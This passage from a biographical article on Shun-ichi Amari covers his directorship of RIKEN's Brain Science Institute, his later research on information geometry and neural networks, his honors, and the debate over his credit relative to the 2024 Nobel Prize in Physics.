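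In February 2009, a year after Amari stepped down, BSI had 50 laboratories. It had closed 15 since its founding and planned to close nine more by the end of 2010. The council's report in RIKEN BSI (2009) credits the practice of closing laboratories to Keiji Tanaka, who had been Amari's deputy and was then acting director. Some of the scientists had retired or moved by choice. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the turnover was due to Amari.

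The council was most critical of the Creating the Brain area. In 2002, before Amari became director, it had praised his work on neural networks but asked BSI to hire a computational neuroscientist who would establish ties with the experimenters. A full outside review followed in the autumn of 2004, and Amari's administration carried out many of its recommendations. It reduced the area to two groups, one for computational neuroscience and one for brain-style computing, and moved a mostly experimental laboratory to a more suitable part of the institute.

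The search for a new head of the Creating the Brain area had not succeeded by 2006. Amari was then running BSI, the area, one of the area's two groups, his own mathematical laboratory and a new neuroinformatics center. The council asked again for a senior appointment and suggested dropping the requirement that the candidate have strong links with industry. BSI later abolished the area and spread its laboratories among new divisions, placing them next to experimenters. Some of the theorists told the 2009 council that they found this stimulating but still needed close contact with one another.

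The neuroinformatics center was the clearest new partnership of his term. Neuroinformatics means building shared databases and software for brain research, and Amari and Nakabayashi had already proposed a program for it in *Engaging Plan for Neuroinformatics in RIKEN BSI*. The center became Japan's branch of the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility in 2006, with Amari as chair. BSI also had a joint research center with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the council wanted the two to exchange more staff. The council also suggested that BSI contribute basic research to a robot project involving Sony and Honda. Its next report gives no sign that this happened, although several groups had by then won substantial grants from industry.

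Much of the job was far from mathematics. In 2006 BSI kept 123,000 mice in 25,000 cages and needed room for more. RIKEN BSI's *Aging and Psychiatric Research Group Review* records that outside committees reviewed laboratories studying Alzheimer's disease and psychiatric disorders in the first months of Amari's term. The committees recommended renewing all the laboratories but found that the two halves of the group had little to do with each other. In slides on brain science and ethics for a Cabinet Office council, Amari asked where treatment ends and enhancement begins, and considered interventions including altered genes, "happiness drugs", electrodes and mind reading.

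The 2006 council judged that the institute's scientific quality was still improving despite the cuts. Susumu Tonegawa, who had run the joint center with MIT, became director on April 1, 2009. He made all laboratory heads independent of the old groups. The institute had tenured positions by the time of the council visit described in RIKEN BSI (2011).

### Later research at RIKEN

Amari continued his research while working as an administrator and returned to it with a small team in 2009. In *The Art of Mathematical Neuroscience*, he wrote that his aim was to find the principles that evolution had built into the brain's circuits. He thought this would require new mathematics such as information geometry.

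For example, in work published in 2002, Amari and Hiroyuki Nakahara used information geometry to separate how often neurons fire from how strongly they tend to fire together. If heads in the earlier two-coin example stands for a neuron firing, the 0.087 bits measure the two neurons' tendency to fire together. With three or more neurons, the method can also detect joint activity that does not show up in any pair.

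With Ryo Karakida and Shotaro Akaho, Amari calculated the Fisher information of very wide deep networks with random weights. They found in 2019 that most directions in weight space have almost no effect on the network's output, while a few have a very large one. This makes it hard to choose a learning rate. Suppose the error has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in another. With a learning rate above 0.002, gradient descent overshoots the minimum in the first direction by more each step. At 0.001, it reaches that minimum in one step but needs about 700,000 steps to get halfway in the other direction. If the Fisher information matches the curvature, the natural gradient with a rate of 0.5 covers half the remaining distance in both directions at every step.

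A method that trains faster can still do worse on new data. In "When does preconditioning help or hurt generalization?" (2021), Amari, then 85, worked with Jimmy Ba, Roger Grosse and others to compare the natural gradient, his best-known algorithm, with ordinary gradient descent on a simplified model with more parameters than examples. The natural gradient did better when the training labels were noisy or the model was of the wrong form, and ordinary gradient descent did better when the labels were clean and the model was right.

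### Teikyo University and public statements on AI

Amari has been a specially appointed professor at Teikyo University in Tokyo since April 2021. He still held that post and his honorary one at RIKEN in November 2025, according to the University of Tokyo's neurointelligence center, IRCN (2025).

Several of his publications since then return to old subjects. Teikyo University's *Syunichi Amari* lists a 2023 paper with Karakida and others on deep networks made of neural fields, the continuous sheets of neurons he had studied in 1977. In their experiments, these networks handled noisy inputs better than conventional ones. The list also shows his 1982 technical report with Hiroshi Nagaoka as accepted for publication in the journal *Information Geometry* in 2026.

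Amari also worked with Takeru Matsuda on a different measure of the distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is how far one would have to move probability, as if it were sand, to turn one distribution into the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a distribution concentrated at 0 and one concentrated elsewhere is infinite whether the second is at 1 or at 100, while the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 100. Amari and Matsuda found in 2024 that estimates based on the Wasserstein distance are less sensitive to mistakes about a distribution's shape, but usually less precise than maximum likelihood when the shape is right.

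In his public statements on AI, Amari's main complaint is that theory has not kept up with the growing scale of the systems. In an August 2025 essay, he wrote that Japan could not match the spending of the large companies and the states behind them, but that it could work out why their systems succeed. He expected such a theory to allow similar performance from much smaller systems, which would use less power and could run on individual factory floors. The natural gradient is only a partial precedent for this hope. The theory identified a better step, but the full calculation takes too much computing for the networks that most need it.

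He was still making the argument in October 2026, according to a Taiwanese report by SunMedia, which does not give the occasion. He described current development as a brute-force philosophy in which adding parameters is enough to succeed. He said that larger models acquire abilities that smaller ones lack and that no one can fully explain why, which creates risks that are hard to foresee. He also expected the gains from scale to run out eventually, but thought no one could predict when.

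In the 2025 essay, Amari also considered whether AI can make scientific discoveries. He thought AI could easily learn to predict eclipses from observations, as people did in ancient times. Kepler went further by recognizing that the planets move in ellipses. To explain why they do, Newton introduced new concepts such as mass, force and universal gravitation. Amari wrote that a leap like Newton's would be difficult for the AI of the time, but that hardly any human could make one either.

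Amari is more worried about what people will do with AI. He pointed out that armed forces were already using it to kill, and he expected misuse to spread and the gap between rich and poor to grow without limit if nothing changed. He also rejected a comfortable future in which machines do most of the work and people live on a basic income, calling it the "self-domestication" of humanity. He hoped instead that work and play would merge, with people taking up science, art or farming as amateurs, but he thought this would be hard to achieve. He wrote that many civilizations have flourished and collapsed, and that the present one is in danger too.

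## Society offices, honors and the dispute over credit

Neural network researchers outside Japan began giving Amari society offices and awards in the late 1980s, when their field revived. In 2024 two other people won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that overlapped with his, and the general press took up the question of how much credit he was due.

### The International Neural Network Society

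In the early 1980s, neural network researchers had no society, journal or regular conference of their own. *Towards building a neural networks community* (Grossberg, 2010) describes how Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain at Boston University, set out to create them. He founded the International Neural Network Society (INNS) in 1987 and invited prominent researchers onto its board. Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima were among the first governors, according to MDWiki's *International Neural Network Society*. The society attracted 3,071 members in its first 14 months.

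Amari's memory of this period differs slightly from the society's records. In his 2025 essay, he writes that he and Fukushima gave invited lectures at the first international conference on neural networks in 1986. The earliest conference listed in INNS's *Past Neural Network Conference General Chairs* took place in San Diego in 1987. IEEE, which sponsored it, also calls it "inaugural" in its *Conference Announcement* (1987) and names five plenary speakers, including Hopfield but not Amari or Fukushima. Amari may be a year off, since Grossberg was already mailing brochures for San Diego on Christmas Eve 1986, or he may mean a smaller, earlier meeting.

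INNS held its first annual meeting in Boston in September 1988. The program, *Annual Meeting of International Neural Network Society*, lists Amari on the committee that chose the papers. The first issue of the society's journal that year included his paper with Kenjiro Maginu on associative memory, according to dblp, a computer science bibliography. In 1989 INNS and IEEE merged their annual meetings into a joint conference, and Amari was general chair of the first one, in Washington.

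The partnership soon ran into trouble. A newsletter, Intelligence (1991), reported that IEEE had grown impatient with slow decisions at INNS and wanted to expand into subjects such as fuzzy logic. Amari became president of INNS in 1993, according to INNS's *Presidents of the International Neural Network Society*. He succeeded Paul Werbos, an American who has his own claim to inventing backpropagation, and served for one year. He also chaired that year's joint conference in Nagoya, but there were also separate conferences in Portland and San Francisco. INNS lists no other joint conference until Houston in 1997.

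Amari is also a fellow of the society. Existing fellows nominate former board members, and the board elects new fellows from these nominees (INNS, 2025). The fellowship is therefore a reward for service as well as research.

### Honors

Amari's main honors, with the reasons for them or the kind of work they recognize, are:

- **1992, IEEE Neural Networks Pioneer Award:** for "pioneering contributions to the mathematical foundations of neural networks"
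- **1995, Japan Academy Prize:** the national academy's award for outstanding research
- **1997, IEEE Emanuel R. Piore Award:** an award for information processing as it relates to computer science
- **2003, C&C Prize:** a prize for work on computers and communications, from a foundation set up by the electronics company NEC
- **2011, Order of the Sacred Treasure, Gold Rays with Neck Ribbon:** for demonstrating the importance of mathematical engineering to modern technology, training young scientists at Tokyo and directing the Brain Science Institute
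- **2012, Person of Cultural Merit:** a government distinction for contributions to Japanese culture and learning, which comes with a pension for life
- **2019, Order of Culture:** Japan's highest honor for the arts and scholarship, presented by the Emperor
- **2025, Kyoto Prize in Advanced Technology:** for opening up the theoretical foundations of AI and establishing information geometry
- **2025, honorary doctorate from the Technical University of Berlin, celebrated in Tokyo that November:** he has a long record of collaboration with researchers there
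- **2026, Funai Achievement Award:** for work on the theory of neural networks and machine learning
- **2027, IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award:** for "foundational contributions to neural network theory and information geometry"

RIKEN's *Shun-ichi Amari receives Award of the Order of the Sacred Treasure* (2011) gives the reasons for the 2011 order. The order is the only honor on the list whose stated reasons include his teaching and administrative work.

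The Kyoto Prize brought him 100 million yen, or more than 600,000 US dollars, according to the Inamori Foundation (2025), which awards it. The prize is given for information science only once every four years. The list of earlier laureates in Springer Nature's *Congratulations to the 2025 Kyoto Prize Laureate in Advanced Technology* (2025) begins with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and includes John McCarthy and Donald Knuth. The Funai award, which Amari received at 90, is worth a hundredth as much, but IPSJ's *FUNAI Achievement Award* requires that the winner still be active and likely to inspire the students who hear the award lecture.

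At the Berlin celebration, the machine learning researcher Klaus-Robert Müller recalled his time as a visiting researcher and described Amari's influence on the field, according to IRCN.

Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Nobel Prize, both received two of the same IEEE awards as Amari. INNS's *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Neural Networks Pioneers Award Winners* lists Hopfield's Pioneer Award in 1997 and Hinton's in 1998, five and six years after Amari's. Both men received the Rosenblatt award before Amari, Hopfield in 2009 and Hinton in 2014, and Werbos received it in 2022, according to *IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award*.

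### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

On October 8, 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton for discoveries and inventions "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The academy's *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes Hopfield's contribution as an associative memory and Hinton's as a method by which a network can find properties in data on its own. Up to three people can share a Nobel Prize, so the academy could have named a third laureate.

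Fortune (2024) reported complaints, from Jürgen Schmidhuber among others, that the prize overlooked Amari and Werbos. Schmidhuber has long argued with Hinton over credit for other ideas. In March 2025 he replied to the announcement of a debate, *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), by calling the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He wrote that the laureates had republished methods that Amari in Japan and Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine had developed in the 1960s and 1970s, and had failed to cite the original papers.

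Schmidhuber's dates are well supported. Amari published a method for training hidden layers by gradient descent in 1967, 19 years before the paper that made backpropagation famous, and he published his associative memory ten years before Hopfield's. But the dates alone don't prove plagiarism, which requires evidence that the later authors took the work from the earlier ones.

The closest thing to such evidence is a remark Amari made to Science Portal. He said that Hopfield's paper doesn't cite his paper on associative memory but does cite a later one on self-organization, which is not directly related. He put this down to some kind of mistake. If he is right, Hopfield knew of Amari and at least some of his work. That makes the omission more awkward, but it doesn't show that Hopfield had read the 1972 paper. Amari says that the laureates "re-discovered" the Japanese ideas and advanced them,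 which is a much milder claim than Schmidhuber's.

The Kyoto Prize citation falls between the two positions. It credits Amari's 1972 analysis of randomly connected networks with influencing the development of Hopfield networks, but does not describe how that influence reached Hopfield.

### What Hopfield added

In his 2025 essay, Amari calls Hopfield's model exactly the same as his own, then corrects himself, saying his own was more general because it could also recall sequences. The comparison is fair as a description of how the two networks store a fixed pattern, but the case for crediting Hopfield rests on what he did with the model.

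His main addition was an energy function, a single number for each state of the network:

*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the values of two units, *w*ᵢⱼ is the connection between them, and the sum counts each pair once. The four-unit network that stored the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) has six pairs. In the stored pattern each pair contributes 1 to the sum, so the energy is −6. With one value wrong, three pairs contribute 1 and three contribute −1, so the energy is 0. With two values wrong, the energy is 2.

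Hopfield also had the units update one at a time, in random order. Suppose the network starts from (1, −1, −1, 1), where the values of units 2 and 4 are wrong:

1. Unit 2 receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and changes to 1. The energy falls from 2 to 0.
2. Unit 4 receives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and changes to −1. The energy falls from 0 to −6, and the network has recovered the pattern.

When all the units update together, the network flips back and forth forever from this starting point. Updating one unit at a time guarantees that the network settles, but not that it reaches the right answer. If unit 1 goes first, the network settles at (−1, −1, 1, 1), the stored pattern with every sign reversed, which also has an energy of −6. The network has to settle because each unit that flips lowers the energy by twice the size of its input, and there are a finite number of states.

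Hopfield's proof requires the connection between two units to be the same in both directions. Amari's sequence networks do not meet that condition, and the one that cycles through three patterns cannot have such an energy function, because it could not keep returning to its starting state if its energy fell at every step. Amari's model therefore covers more kinds of behavior, but Hopfield's proof gives a simple guarantee for the most important kind.

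The energy function also made the network look familiar to physicists. Each unit behaves like an atom in a magnetic material whose spin makes it a tiny magnet, an analogy that the Society for Neuroscience (SfN, 2024) uses to explain the prize. Physicists already had tools for studying such materials, and Hopfield gave them a new use for these tools, which was to work out how many random patterns a network can hold. In his simulations, recall became unreliable beyond about 0.15 patterns per unit, or 15 patterns for a network of 100 units. Three years later, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky derived a limit of about 0.14 from the physics of disordered magnets. Amari and Maginu's 1988 paper also deals with random patterns and belongs to this later research. Schmidhuber, who describes Hopfield's paper in his 2022 history as a republication of the Amari network, also notes that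 it analyzed storage capacity.

Amari and Nakano are not the only people with earlier claims. Grossberg writes that he introduced what is sometimes called the Hopfield model, after a 1984 article, when he was an undergraduate in 1957–58. If credit went only to the first person to write down the equations, there would be a long argument about who that was, and it might not be Amari.

### Hinton, Rumelhart and backpropagation

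In 1986, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation famous. Amari told Science Portal that its idea was exactly the same as his from 1967. The principle is the same, but Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had a more efficient calculation and also showed what a network trained this way could learn.

In one demonstration, the researchers trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, such as who is whose father or aunt. The network received each person only as an arbitrary label, yet its hidden neurons came to represent features no one had specified, such as generation and branch of the family. Amari's simulation in the 1960s had shown that hidden layers could learn, but gave far less reason to think that they would learn anything interesting. Amari points out that faster computers helped the later group.

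Hinton was not the first to discover backpropagation either. The IEEE society gave Werbos its Pioneer Award in 1995 for the "original discovery" of the method, and INNS's *Society History* calls the 1980s work a "rediscovery". After the Nobel announcement, the commentator Gary Marcus defended Werbos's priority. His *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* compares the later authors to Voltaire, who popularized Newton's discoveries on the Continent but had no claim to them. The comparison is a little unfair to the 1986 paper, since its family trees result was new.

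All of this may be irrelevant. Grossberg had also criticized the prizes on a computational neuroscience mailing list, and a reply, *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (2024), pointed out that Hinton's prize was for the Boltzmann machine, not backpropagation. Hinton developed the Boltzmann machine with Terrence Sejnowski and others in the 1980s by adding chance and hidden units to Hopfield's network. A unit with a positive input does not always switch on. With an input of 1, for example, it might do so 73 percent of the time. The network can then learn which patterns are common in its data and produce new ones like them, instead of only recalling stored patterns.

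If Hinton won his half of the prize for the Boltzmann machine, Amari's 1967 paper is not a direct precedent for that work. Amari's 1972 associative memory then matters more to his case, because both laureates' networks have the same basic form. Marcus, however, thought it was still not entirely clear what Hinton had won for. He also quoted Steve Hanson, a longtime defender of Hinton, as agreeing that the Nobel committee did not know the history of neural networks very well.

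Amari's work on associative memory would easily have justified a third share for him. His work on hidden layers makes a weaker case, since Werbos has at least as good a claim to backpropagation and Ivakhnenko had earlier trained deep networks by another method.

### Amari's own position

Amari responded two days after the announcement in *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari, RIKEN Honorary Science Advisor* (Amari, 2024). He said he was very pleased, and wrote that the origins of the field "can in part be traced to Japan". He praised Hopfield for using simulations to assess how much an associative memory can hold, and for attracting many theoretical physicists to the subject. He credited Hinton with the Boltzmann machine, among other things, and with predicting what deep networks would be able to do. He also noted that large generative models now use a generalized form of associative memory as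 their attention mechanism, which lets them draw on relevant earlier text.

The Japanese version of the comment says that the field has origins in Japan "as well". Amari told Science Portal that while drafting it he wondered whether to leave those words out. He kept them because Japanese researchers had built on the work of pioneers such as Rosenblatt, and he thought it would be disrespectful to claim the whole origin for Japan.

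In the same interview he was blunter about what he thought Japan had done first. He said he was the first to propose training the perceptron by stochastic gradient descent, that a model identical to Hopfield's had already come out in Japan, and that the mechanism of deep learning was basically that of Fukushima's neocognitron. He also said that by 1986 people had completely forgotten his group's theory. That may be true of the 1967 paper, but Amari himself was still known in the field and was running its main conference in 1989.

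By August 2025 he had concluded that the committee had considered only work from the 1980s onward that contributed directly to present-day AI, without going back to the sources of the ideas. He called this reasonable in its way. In his account, Japan had the early ideas but lacked both the vision to turn them into technology and new industries and the ability to carry that out.
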